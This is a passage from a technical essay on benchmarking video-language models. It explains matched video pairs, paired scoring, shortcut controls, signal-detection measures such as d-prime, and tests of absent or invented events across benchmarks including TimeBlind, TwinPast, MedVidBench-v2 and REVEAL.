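One of the 840 questions is harder to answer that way. The clip runs backwards, from a butterfly beside its chrysalis to the chrysalis alone, and the two options describe the forward and the reversed change. All nine open models chose the forward change, and so did Claude Opus 5 without tools. With tools, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra both chose the reversed change. A system that followed the change would get this question right, but so would a system that always chose the less usual option. To tell them apart, a tester would also have to ask about the clip running forwards.

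## Do matched pairs of videos settle the matter?

Showing the butterfly clip in both directions would create a minimal pair, two nearly identical videos that differ in the event and so require different answers. In another pair, a woman opens a refrigerator in one video and closes it in the other, with the same kitchen, clothes and camera angle. A tester asks "Does she open the refrigerator?" about each video separately, and the right answer is yes for the first and no for the second. Wu and colleagues write that such pairs block solutions based on appearance alone.

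A system that ignores the video and always gives the same answer to the same question is right about one video in each pair, like a bag of frames judging a clip and its reverse. It therefore scores exactly 50%, whatever it can guess from the wording. Paired scoring gives credit only if a system answers all the linked questions about a pair correctly, so this system scores zero.

A system that ignores the video but varies its answers can score above zero. If it says "yes" with probability *p* each time, its chance of saying "yes" to the opening video and "no" to the closing one is

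*p*(1 − *p*)

A system that guesses evenly between the two answers has an expected paired score of 25%. A preference for one answer lowers the score below that level, and the score approaches zero as the preference grows.

### Two videos and two questions

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TimeBlind*, ask two opposite questions about each pair of videos. If one video shows a man opening a door and the other shows him closing it, the right answers could be:

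| | "Does he open the door?" | "Does he close the door?" |
|---|---|---|
| He opens it | Yes | No |
| He closes it | No | Yes |

The benchmark has 600 of these instances, or 2,400 combinations of a video and a question. It uses four scores:

- Accuracy is the percentage of the 2,400 combinations that the system gets right. Chance is 50%.
- Video accuracy requires right answers to both questions about one video. Chance is 25%.
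- Question accuracy requires right answers to one question for both videos. Chance is 25%.
- Instance accuracy requires all four right answers. Chance is (1/2)⁴, or one in sixteen (6.25%).

A system that ignores the videos can still reach 50% video accuracy. If it always answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, it gets both right for the opening video and both wrong for the closing one. Its question accuracy and instance accuracy are zero.

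GPT-5 wrote the descriptions of the videos and the questions. Ten people then filmed 57.7% of the videos, with instructions to keep the people, props, scene and camera angle the same within a pair. Another 24.0% came from the internet, with both clips in a pair taken from the same source video where possible, and the remaining 18.3% came from simulation software. Two annotators independently checked each instance for unwanted differences, unclear questions and wrong answers, and Li and colleagues kept only the instances that both fully approved. The videos last 8.5 seconds on average.

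The table shows some of the results. The models received one frame per second.

| System | Accuracy | Video accuracy | Question accuracy | Instance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 66.0% | 60.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 67.2% | 58.5% | 46.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 68.7% | 52.4% | 41.0% | 31.2% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 57.8% | 34.8% | 18.1% | 9.6% |
| People | 99.3% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.2% |

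People made almost no mistakes, even though each of the four combinations in an instance went to a different annotator so that nobody could infer one answer from another. GPT-5 helped write the test, which could have favoured it, but it scored about the same (48.0%) on 50 extra instances that people wrote.

LLaVA-Video-7B's accuracy is above chance, but its question accuracy is below the 25% that a random guesser would reach. A system that answers one question about a pair gets both videos right, gets both wrong, or gives the same answer twice and is right once. Accuracy is therefore question accuracy plus half the share of repeated answers, so

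share of repeated answers = 2 × (accuracy − question accuracy)

For LLaVA-Video-7B this is 79%, assuming that it always chose one of the two options. For GPT-5 it is 38%.

GPT-5's errors also cluster within instances. If it had a 77.3% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, it would get all four right in about 36% of instances (0.773⁴). It did so in 46.3%, so it handles some instances reliably and often fails on others. This is still below the 57% it would have reached, with the same accuracy per question, if it had fully understood some instances and guessed on the rest.

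Only about a third of the instances are about which event happened. GPT-5's instance accuracy was 58.3% on these and 62.5% on the subset about fine-grained actions such as opening and closing. It was 32.4% on questions about how an event unfolds, such as its speed or force, and 48.4% on questions about how several events are related. The overall score therefore understates how well GPT-5 can tell one event from another.

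### What GPT-5 could do with less

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with less information:

| Input | Accuracy | Instance accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in order | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| One random frame | 52.2% | 4.5% |
| Shuffled frames | 49.6% | 3.0% |
| Question only | 47.3% | 1.5% |

They correctly conclude from the last row that the test requires visual information, but this follows from the design, since any system that ignores the video will score about 50% on these pairs. The question-only test can't show whether the wording contains clues, because the pairs cancel out any clues. GPT-5 scored 47.3%, slightly below 50%, perhaps because it sometimes gave no usable answer.

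The tests with frames are more informative because the frames differ between the two videos. If the position of a hand in a typical frame were enough to identify the event, GPT-5 should have scored further above chance with one frame than it did.

However, the score for shuffled frames is suspiciously low. Some of the questions don't depend on frame order, such as whether a person waves slightly or broadly, or holds a cup briefly or for a long time. GPT-5 should have been able to answer some of these from shuffled frames. The shuffling itself may have made GPT-5 worse at using the frames, in which case the score understates how much information they contain without their order.

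### From Vinoground to TwinPast

The videos in earlier pairs had less in common. Zhang, Cai and Lee (2024) built *Vinoground* from pairs of captions with the same words in a different order, such as "the man eats then watches TV" and "the man watches TV then eats". GPT-4 wrote the captions, and the researchers searched an existing video collection and YouTube for real clips to match them. They wanted natural footage because earlier tests had reversed clips or joined unrelated ones, which can look odd.

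Vinoground has 500 matched pairs of captioned videos. Its text score requires a system to choose the right caption for both videos, and its video score requires it to choose the right video for both captions. In October 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, scored about 50% on each, compared with about 90% for people and 25% for guessing. But the two videos in a pair can show different men in different rooms, so the pairs control for differences in wording much better than for visual differences.

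The Minimal Video Pairs benchmark uses more closely matched videos, and far more of them. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) presents 55,000 questions from nine sources, including first-person videos, recordings of robots and psychologists' tests of intuitive physics. Each question applies to two visually similar videos with opposite answers. The best open model in 2025 got 40.2% of the pairs right, compared with 92.9% for people and 25% for guessing. According to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, a web page that tracks results on the benchmark, an automatic process matched the videos. Automatic matching makes such a large collection possible, but gives less control than filming both videos for the purpose, as most of TimeBlind's recorders did.

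In *TwinPast*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made part of the two videos in each pair identical. They were studying streaming systems, which process a video as it arrives and may have to answer questions about something that is no longer visible. They reviewed 400 questions from two existing benchmarks, all about earlier events, and found that the last three or four frames were enough to answer 32% of them.

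The two videos in each TwinPast pair show different earlier events but have the same ending, question and answer options. In one pair, a person puts lids on a pink container and a white tub, in opposite orders. Both videos then show the same scene of someone preparing food, and the question is which lid went on first. TwinPast has 350 pairs, and the shared ending lasts at least five seconds and typically 30.

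With only the last four frames, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B got 42% of single answers right but none of the pairs. With 64 frames from the whole video, it got 34% of the pairs right. Yang and colleagues split the paired score into two factors:

paired score = (share of pairs with two different valid answers) × (share of those pairs with both answers right)

The table shows results from October 2026. Some questions have four or six options, so guessing scores less than 25%.

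| System | Paired score | Different answers | Both right when different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.4% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 82.9% | 89.1% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime (streaming) | 49.1% | 57.1% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, 64 frames | 34.0% | 48.3% | 70.4% |
| People who could replay the video | 88.3% | 91.1% | 96.9% |
| People who watched once | 65.4% | 70.9% | 92.3% |
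| Random guessing | 17.8% | 59.6% | 29.9% |

Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 320 of the 350 pairs, 11 more than people who could replay the video. The Realtime model was the best of the streaming systems. It scored lower than its ordinary counterpart mainly because it gave different answers to the two videos in a pair less often.

Gemini 4 Argon's 91.4% on TwinPast is much higher than Gemini 3 Pro's 48.2% on TimeBlind, but the scores aren't directly comparable. TimeBlind's instance accuracy requires four right answers and TwinPast's score requires two, so TimeBlind's question accuracy, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.2%, is a closer match. TwinPast's questions also cover different things, such as the colour of an earlier object or the number of times someone clapped. Still, Qwen3-VL-8B scored almost the same on both, with 34.5% question accuracy on TimeBlind and 34.0% on TwinPast. This suggests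 that TwinPast isn't simply the easier test and that the newer Gemini is considerably better at following what happens in a video, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one small model that received different numbers of frames on the two benchmarks.

### Pairs of captions

A tester can also keep the same video and change the text. *VELOCITI*, by Saravanan, Gupta and colleagues, uses ten-second film clips, each with a true and a false caption. The system judges each caption separately and gets credit only if it accepts the true one and rejects the false one, so random guessing would score 25%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best of the 2024 models tested, with 49.3%, while people scored 93.0%.

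A system choosing between a true and a false caption for the same video can ignore the video and pick the more plausible caption, a shortcut that video pairs prevent. A language model that judged only plausibility picked the true caption 67.6% of the time when the false one described another action, and 58.3% of the time across all seven of the benchmark's tests, compared with 50% for guessing.

They can also let a system use a visual shortcut. In one clip, a man in grey pants spins on one leg. If the false caption says that a warrior in brown is spinning, the system only has to check who is present, because no warrior appears in the clip. It has to work out who is doing what if the caption instead names the man in the black hat, who does appear. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 63.7% when the false caption named someone absent and 45.4% when it named someone else in the clip.

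Strict scoring matters here too. When Saravanan and colleagues required only that a model give the true caption a higher probability of "yes" than the false one, LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 83.6%. When the model had to accept the true caption and reject the false one, it scored 43.1%, because it often accepted both. Caption order also affected results when both captions were shown at once as options A and B. Qwen2-VL-7B chose the true caption 88.0% of the time when it was option B, but only 38.9% when it was option A.

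### Failing a pair after detecting the event

A system can detect an event and still fail a matched pair because it answers unreliably. Suppose one system detects every event but gets 10% of its answers wrong through random slips. It would get 81% of pairs right and 66% of TimeBlind's four-part instances. Suppose another system detects the events in 80% of instances and ignores the video in the rest. Both systems would get 90% of single answers right, but the second would get 80% of instances right, more than the system that detects every event.

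A tester can tell the two systems apart by asking each question several times. If the first system's errors are independent, taking the majority of three answers reduces its error rate from 10% to 2.8% and raises its instance accuracy to 89%. The second system doesn't improve, because it keeps giving the same answer to both videos.

Random variation can also raise a paired score. Yang and colleagues allow for this by counting reversed pairs, in which the system gives each video the other's correct answer. If a system's answers vary for reasons unrelated to the video, it should produce about as many reversed pairs as correct ones. With only the shared final frames, the model DeepSeek-Flash got 11 pairs right and reversed 13. With 64 frames from the whole video, it got 149 right and reversed 12, so very little of its success can be due to random variation.

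The share of repeated answers should be interpreted more cautiously. Yang and colleagues conclude that streaming systems fail mainly because they don't distinguish the two histories. But when there are only two options, as in 217 of the 350 pairs, a single error makes the two answers identical. If a system made random errors on 20% of its answers, it would give the same answer twice in 32% of those pairs and reverse the answers in 4%. The best streaming system reversed the answers in fewer than 1% of all pairs, so random errors probably don't explain most of its repeated answers.

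Wrong answers to both videos in a pair can show that a system noticed the difference between them. One question in TwinPast asks whether an oven door was open or closed at the end of the first kitchen shot. The door closes in one video and opens in the other. A streaming system called ReKV answered "open" for the first and "closed" for the second, although its input included frames from both the start and the end of the shot. Both times, it reported how the door looked at the start. Paired scoring gives it zero, the same score as a system that ignored the door.

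Memory can also cause failures. When Yang and colleagues removed the shared ending, so that the question came straight after the events, the paired score of a system called OneStreamer rose from 26.3% to 52.3%. Part of its difficulty was therefore keeping or using the information. In one case, its written memory recorded that a spray bottle went into a box before a hairbrush, but the system answered that the hairbrush went in first.

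Testing the video encoder without the language model can help show where information is lost. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) adapts Minimal Video Pairs to do this. It leaves the encoder unchanged and uses a simple classifier to predict from the encoder's features whether each video is physically plausible. Both predictions in a pair must still be correct. If the classifier succeeds where the full model fails, the encoder has kept the difference between the videos and the problem arises later in the model.

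Sometimes the difference never reaches the system. One TimeBlind pair shows a person shaking a cup and holding it still. If the person shakes the cup twice a second and the model receives one frame per second, the cup may be in the same place in every frame. The check is to raise the frame rate:

| Model | 1 frame per second | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 46.3% | 51.0% | 49.3% |
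| Molmo2-8B | 31.2% | 31.7% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 25.8% | 35.0% | 26.5% |

Missing frames explain some of the failures, but Gemini 3 Pro scores 42 points below people even at its best frame rate. The drop at ten frames per second can't come from a lack of information, so the models must have trouble using so many frames. Some pairs may be impossible to tell apart at one frame per second, but Li and colleagues list the same 98.2% for people at every rate, probably because people watched the videos rather than sampled frames.

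### Passing a pair without following the event

Two videos in a pair always differ in more than the event. When someone films something being opened and then closed, the light may change slightly and the person may stand differently. Such a difference helps a system only if it can link the difference to the right answer. If the closing video is brighter, a system can tell the two videos apart, but it has no basis for linking brightness to closing unless closing videos are brighter throughout the benchmark or its training data.

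Posture is a more serious problem because it is regularly connected with the event. For example, hand positions can distinguish opening a door from closing it. If posture indicates the correct event in both videos for 80% of the pairs, a system that relies only on posture could get a paired score of 80%. Editing can leave similar clues. Some of TwinPast's videos come from a collection that pairs original videos with edited versions, so a system might learn to recognise the edited ones and give the less usual answer for them.

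To test whether leftover differences between paired videos made TimeBlind easier, Li and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the videos in each pair were. GPT-5's instance accuracy was 45.6% on the most similar 30% of pairs and 47.8% on the least similar 30%. The small gap suggests that the leftover differences didn't help much, but each group has only about 180 instances, so the comparison could miss a real advantage of several points. The similarity measure also averages the frames, which can hide small differences, such as a change in the position of a hand.

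TwinPast includes a more direct check. In 175 pairs, annotators marked the parts of the picture that determine the answer, and the researchers covered those parts with grey rectangles at the same places and times in both videos. Gemini 4 Argon's paired score fell from 91.4% to 18.9%. When they covered an equal area elsewhere, it fell only to 90.3%. If the model had relied on lighting or editing traces in other parts of the picture, covering the event should have made much less difference. But the rectangles also hide posture and any editing traces around the objects, so this check can't rule out that the model relies on those.

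Training on similar pairs could also raise a model's score. The model might learn to use the direction of movement, which would be a real improvement, or it might learn features specific to the benchmark, such as how its simulated videos look. Some of TwinPast's videos come from Minimal Video Pairs and other published datasets, which may have been in a model's training data. Yang and colleagues wrote new questions or reworded old ones, so memorised answers are less useful, but the events may still be familiar.

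Testers can check for this by running the model on new pairs from a different source. If the model has learned to follow events, it should keep most of its gain whether people filmed the new pairs, found them online or simulated them. Testers should also show the model one video at a time, as TimeBlind does. For their video score, Zhang and colleagues joined the two videos with a black screen between them, so a model only had to decide which one fitted the caption better.

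Even a perfect score on such pairs doesn't rule out one shortcut. A video of a door opening starts with the door shut, and a video of it closing starts with the door open, so a system can solve every pair of this kind from the first frame alone. TimeBlind's controls wouldn't detect this, because a random frame usually isn't the first one and shuffling hides which frame came first. A tester could check for it by giving the system only the first frame and telling it that the video starts there. The tester could also film a third video, in which a man reaches for the shut door and then walks away. A system that relies on the first frame would answer that he opened it.

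## Does the system notice when the event did not happen?

Most benchmarks leave out videos in which the event doesn't happen, such as one where a man reaches for a shut door and walks away without opening it. In Kinetics, every clip shows one of the 400 listed actions, so a system only has to find the label that fits best. Multiple-choice questions usually have the same weakness, because one of the options is right. Someone watching security footage has to decide whether any listed event has happened, and usually none has. A benchmark in which some listed event always occurs can't measure false alarms, where a system reports an event that didn't happen.

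*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) removed the right option from video questions and found that models overwhelmingly chose a plausible wrong option instead of noticing that none was right. The models did worse on questions about time, where the wrong options were closer in meaning to the missing answer. Asking them to reason step by step helped substantially, but they still often failed.

Temporal grounding has the same problem. *Investigating Query-Insensitive Behavior in Spatio-Temporal Video Grounding* (Kołodziejczyk, Presta and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that mark when and where in the picture an event happens. The systems still returned plausible answers when the description was unrelated to the video, and even when there was no description.

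### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

Signal detection theory describes how well an observer tells the presence of something from its absence. The hit rate *H* is the share of videos with the event for which a system answers "yes". The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of videos without the event for which it also answers "yes". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that the theory models an observer who answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Two numbers then describe the observer:

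*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. The sensitivity *d′* ("d-prime") is zero if the system can't tell the two kinds of video apart, and grows as it separates them better. The criterion *c* is negative if the system tends to answer "yes" and positive if it tends to answer "no".

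A system with 90% hits and 5% false alarms has a *d′* of 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.93. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which uses *d′* for photographs of animals, describes a value of 3 as near the ceiling.

Even so, most of this system's alarms will be wrong if the event is rare. Suppose the event happens in 1% of 10,000 short windows of video. The system detects it in 90 of the 100 windows that contain it, and raises 495 false alarms in the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. If *p* is the share of windows with the event, the general formula is

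share of correct alarms = *pH* / [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

On a test in which half of the windows contain the event, 95% of the same system's alarms would be correct.

A tester can also change the results by moving the threshold. The next table shows three versions of the system with the same *d′* of 2.93.

| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy if 90% of windows contain the event | Correct alarms if 1% do |
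|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 19% | 96% | 5% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 91% | 15% |
| High | 43% | 0.1% | 49% | 81% |

The low threshold gives the best accuracy when almost every window contains the event, but it also gives the most false alarms when almost none do. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of damaged buildings, similarly warns that answering "yes" more readily can raise a system's accuracy on a benchmark with many positive cases, even if the system is no better at telling positive cases from negative ones.

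### A surgical benchmark with empty answers

In *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models*, Gao, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) built MedVidBench-v2, which has 34 tasks based on 18 collections of surgical and clinical videos. They checked its questions and scoring rules by working out how well a system could do without the video.

One task concerns the Critical View of Safety, three conditions that a surgeon should meet before cutting the structures that connect to the gallbladder. A system must state when the surgeon first meets each condition, if ever, and whether the surgeon has achieved the view at the end. The standard score averages accuracy over these answers. In most cases the surgeon never meets the condition within the test video, so always answering "never met" scored 66.4 out of 100, higher than every trained model.

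Gao and colleagues replaced this score with the average of two accuracies, one for conditions the surgeon meets and one for conditions the surgeon doesn't meet. A model that always gives the same answer then scores 50. The best model scored 51.1, but the task has only 137 questions, and the score could change by 1.5 points between runs of the same model. So there's no good evidence that any of the models can do this task.

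Other tasks ask when an action or a stage of an operation happens. The researchers included clips without the event and told systems to answer "none" for these. They used the same question format whether or not the event occurs, so that the wording wouldn't reveal the answer. "None" makes up 22% to 34% of the training answers in every such task and dataset, and 30% of the test answers overall.

Temporal F1, the usual score for these tasks, is higher when a system's intervals match the true ones and lower when it returns extra intervals or misses some. An interval matches if its intersection over union (IoU) with a true interval is at least 0.5. If the event doesn't occur, answering "none" gets full credit. A system that always answered "none" scored 35.9 on this test, slightly above 30, probably because the researchers averaged over datasets and tasks rather than over questions.

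The clips can also be a shortcut, because the researchers cut each clip that contains an event around that event. They therefore made a second test by cutting whole recordings into fixed-length windows from a random starting point, regardless of where the events were. Of the 2,268 questions about when something happens in these "blind windows", 515 concern a window that contains the event and 1,753 a window that doesn't. Trained models scored 78 to 79 on this test, only about 7 to 8 points more than the 70.6 scored by always answering "none".

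Temporal F1 combines two abilities, deciding whether an event occurs and locating it. Gao and colleagues report them separately. Presence is the average of two rates: how often a system returns any interval when the event occurs, and how often it answers "none" when the event doesn't. Localisation is the F1 score on only the questions where the event occurs. The table shows results on the first test, with *d′* calculated from the two rates.

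| System | Temporal F1 | Returns an interval when the event occurs | Answers "none" when it doesn't | Presence | Localisation | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "none" | 35.9 | 0% | 100% | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 33.5 | 4.9% | 91.7% | 48.3 | 0.6 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 32.4 | 28.4% | 77.4% | 52.9 | 7.0 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17.4 | 98.9% | 6.4% | 52.7 | 24.4 | 0.77 |
| Trained 4B model | 55.2 | 78.7% | 86.9% | 82.8 | 36.7 | 1.92 |
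| Same model after reinforcement learning | 54.0 | 87.9% | 76.3% | 82.1 | 40.8 | 1.89 |

Hulu-Med-7B, a medical model, almost always answered "none" and found almost no events. Qwen3.8-27B almost always returned an interval and was much better at finding events. Yet its F1 was only about half of Hulu-Med-7B's, so choosing between them by F1 would mean picking the wrong model.

The last two rows differ in a way that F1 barely shows. Reinforcement learning, which here rewarded answers by their benchmark scores, raised the hit rate by nine points and the false-alarm rate by almost eleven. The model's *d′* barely changed, so on these clips it had mainly become more likely to report an event, whether or not it happened. It did improve on the blind windows, where presence rose from 82.7 to 86.7 and localisation from 50.3 to 57.7.

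These values of *d′* are rough because the rates are averages over several tasks. The comparison between trained and untrained models also needs caution. The untrained models had only one worked example, and some of their errors may come from unfamiliar surgical terms or a different definition of where a stage begins. Their performance also varied, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, reached a presence score of 69.2 on the blind windows.

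### False claims and missing evidence

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models accept a user's false claim about what happened in a first-person video. A language model wrote a true statement about each video and then made it false, for example by reversing the order of two events or replacing "slicing" with "mincing". The user in the prompt claimed to be a video expert who had observed the false version, and asked whether it was true.

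REVEAL also includes tests in which the evidence is missing. In one, models were shown a black screen or an unrelated video and asked about the first action, the last action or the order of actions in a recipe. The correct answer was that the video was blank or the action absent. In another, the researchers cut an action out of a video, presented the rest as complete and asked models to choose the sequence that the video still showed.

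| System | Rejects false claim | Correct on black screen | Correct on unrelated video | Correct after a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.6% | 100% | 96.1% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 9.3% | 72.4% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 48.1% | 56.8% | 27.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.6% | 14.9% | 19.2% | 40.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 25.5% | 18.1% | 20.5% | 30.0% |

Ten of the eleven models tested on false claims scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that the models have a systematic bias towards agreement, which fits the data. But they acknowledge that they didn't test the same models on true claims, so the results give a false-alarm rate without a hit rate. A model that always disagreed would score 100% on this test.

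Without a hit rate, the results also can't show how well a model distinguishes true claims from false ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B accepted 61.4% of the false claims. Its *d′* would be zero if it also accepted 61.4% of true claims, but about 1.4 if it accepted 95% of them. In the second case, it would be detecting many of the changes despite its tendency to agree.

The table suggests that a black screen is a poor substitute for an ordinary video without the event. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually failed on black screens but did fairly well on unrelated videos, while GPT-5-nano did the opposite. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how the strongest systems of late 2026 would do.

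Cutting out an action raises a different problem, because viewers can often infer it from what has changed, as with the broken glass. When Sethuraman and colleagues asked for a summary instead of a choice, they counted any mention of content that was no longer visible as an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 38% of the summaries and people on 78%. Some of those errors may be reasonable inferences, but they are still errors if the task is to report only what the video shows.

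### Invented events

Some benchmarks, such as EventHallusion, test whether a system invents an event because it usually happens in the setting shown. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026), a survey of such errors, describes EventHallusion as targeting the assumption that someone is cooking because the video shows a kitchen.

According to *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026), EventHallusion has 397 videos in three groups. In 109, rare events happen throughout, so a system that reports the usual event will be wrong. Another 193 mix common and rare events. The last 95 come with misleading questions that suggest an event absent from the video. Systems answer 409 questions with two possible answers each, and also describe the videos in the first two groups in their own words.

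The three groups test different things. A system that reports the usual event in a rare-event video has failed to recognise what happened, but it may still be able to tell when nothing happened. The misleading questions test more directly whether a system notices that an event is absent. But if the correct answer is always "no", a system can score perfectly by answering "no" every time, so its score is informative only alongside its score on questions about events that do occur.

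The survey found only three benchmarks of this kind, all limited to short clips. One of the others, NOAH, has more than 60,000 test items based on about 9,000 edited videos. The edits insert a clip that doesn't fit the rest of the video, and the benchmark tests whether a system ignores that clip and reports an event that would fit better.

### Missed or misunderstood?

A system can answer "no" because the event didn't happen or because it missed the event. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) distinguishes missed events from other errors by comparing a system's list of events with the true one. The system can miss an event, hallucinate one that didn't happen, displace one by reporting it at the wrong time, or misidentify one by reporting it at the right time with the wrong description.

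Brief events make it especially hard to tell why a system failed, because they can fall between the sampled frames. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 videos for *Moment-Video*, with questions about brief events such as a falling object or a change on a computer screen. In a sample of 300 questions, they marked 609 events that a viewer needed to see to answer them. Half lasted 0.54 seconds or less.

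The best of 34 models, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly. It scored 50.4% on questions about whether an event occurred or what had changed. People scored 84.3% on a sample of 200 questions. The scoring is strict because about three-quarters of the questions have no answer options, and on the rest a model must choose the right option in every order in which the options appear.

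More frames helped some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 26.9% at one frame per second to 38.3% at five, but fell back to 36.6% at sixteen. Liu and colleagues then had two annotators compare the frames that models received with the question and the right answer, to check whether the frames contained enough evidence. A frame from the event wasn't automatically enough, because it might not show the direction of a movement or every repetition of an action.

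The frames clearly showed only 42% to 44% of the 609 events at one frame per second, but 90% to 97% at eight. For the four open models tested at eight frames per second, the annotators judged the evidence sufficient on 278 to 291 of the 300 questions, but the models answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly. Each model gave at least 190 wrong answers despite sufficient evidence, and at most 22 questions lacked it, so missing frames can explain only a small part of the errors.

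The annotators may have found the evidence more easily because they knew the right answer. Their judgements also don't show whether a model overlooked the event in the frames or noticed it but misunderstood it. Liu and colleagues tried to find out by asking three models when the relevant events happened. The models located all the relevant events on at most 10% of the questions, and their answers were 13 to 16 points more accurate on those questions than on the rest. This suggests many errors begin with a failure to find the event. However, a predicted time span counted as a match only if its IoU with the true span was at least 0.5. For a half-second event, a prediction of the right length could therefore be at most about 0.17 seconds early or late. Some models may have noticed the event but given its time too imprecisely to match.

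Moment-Video reveals much less about false alarms, because every video contains at least one clear brief event. When the researchers removed the event frames from the videos for the 300 sampled questions, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B fell from 30.7% to 15.7%. But they still scored its answers against the original event, so a model that correctly reported that nothing happened in the shortened video would usually have received no credit.

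### Choosing videos without the event

As in the four-way test, videos without the event should resemble those with it. Different videos can reveal different shortcuts:

| What happens instead | What a false alarm may indicate |
|---|---|
| The refrigerator stays shut and nobody is near it | The system relies on the place or the object |
| A woman wipes the refrigerator door | It relies on movement near the object |
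| She pulls the handle, but the door sticks | It relies on the start of the action |
| She mimes opening it with her hand in front of the handle | It relies on the body's movement |
| The door is open from the first frame | It relies on the result rather than the change |

The tester needs a precise rule for interrupted actions before scoring them. If a door opens by a centimetre and falls shut, the movement would count as an opening under the surveillance rulebook's definition, but an ordinary viewer might not call it one.

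*Learning to Refuse* (2025) applies a similar idea to temporal grounding. It pairs videos with descriptions that almost fit. The eleven kinds of mismatch include a missing object, a different order of actions and a different movement. Training on these descriptions made a model better at rejecting all eleven kinds. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) uses pairs of videos, one in which an event occurs and one in which it doesn't, so that a model can't answer correctly just by completing a familiar sequence.

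Near misses are useful for finding shortcuts, but they are rare in most footage, so a test with many of them is a poor guide to how many false alarms a system will raise in use. Suppose a system raises false alarms in 40% of near misses and 1% of uneventful windows. A test with equal numbers of both would give a false-alarm rate of 20.5%. If near misses make up only 2% of the windows without the event in real footage, the rate there is about 1.8%. If the system also detects 90% of events, and events occur in 1% of windows, 34% of its alarms in real footage would be correct. A tester using the 20.5% rate would predict only 4%. Testers should therefore report a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of video and combine the rates according to how often each kind occurs.

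Measuring a low false-alarm rate also requires many windows. A system that raises no false alarms in 300 independent windows may still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. If the event also occurs in about 1% of windows, more than half of the system's alarms could be wrong. A false-alarm rate of zero also can't be used in the formula for *d′*, because *z*(0) is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of cases before calculating each rate.

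### Can a system do well by declining everything?

Tests of absent events may reward caution rather than detection. A system that never reports an event has no false alarms, and a developer can reduce false alarms just by making a system more likely to answer "no". *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) makes a related distinction between two reasons a model may invent things. It may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may make claims too readily when it is uncertain. Raising the threshold for making a claim helps with the second problem but not the first.

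A system that rejects everything would get a perfect score on any test that reports only false alarms. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports some models' accuracy only on questions about false content. Those questions come from VideoHallucer, which normally guards against this problem by pairing each one with a basic question and scoring the two together.

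The objection is much weaker when a test also includes the event and reports hits. Hulu-Med-7B had a respectable temporal F1, but its hit rate was only 4.9%. If systems give a confidence for each answer, a tester can also set their thresholds to produce the same false-alarm rate and then compare hit rates, so that a system gains no advantage just by being more cautious.

How cautious a system should be depends on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose a pool's camera system watches for swimmers in trouble, and there are 100 emergencies in 10,000 windows. With the low threshold from the earlier example, the system misses two emergencies and raises about 1,900 false alarms. With the high threshold, it raises ten false alarms but misses 57 emergencies. If a lifeguard can check an alarm with a glance, the low threshold is clearly better, even though 95% of its alarms are false.

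Systems should also be able to answer "I can't tell". If a wall hides the swimmer, "no" is a guess, and scoring it as a correct rejection when the swimmer is safe would reward the guess. A tester can count "I can't tell" answers separately for videos with and without the event, and check whether people can tell what happened from the same frames. Otherwise, a system could avoid being marked for misses by declining to answer whenever the event occurs.

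## Does the answer rest on the frames that contain the event?

Even when the event happens, a system can give the right time for it without finding it. *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in temporal grounding. In one example from Charades-STA, the query is "another person is fixing a doorknob", and the annotated event lasts from 13.2 to 23.7 seconds. An answer counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with that interval is at least 0.5.

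A system may reach that threshold because it found the person at the door. It may also have answered from the query alone, or used an annotation-style shortcut by learning how long annotated intervals usually are and where in a video they tend to fall. Always answering "0 to 10 seconds" is correct for 31.7% of the test questions, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open video language model, gets 48.0% with the video.

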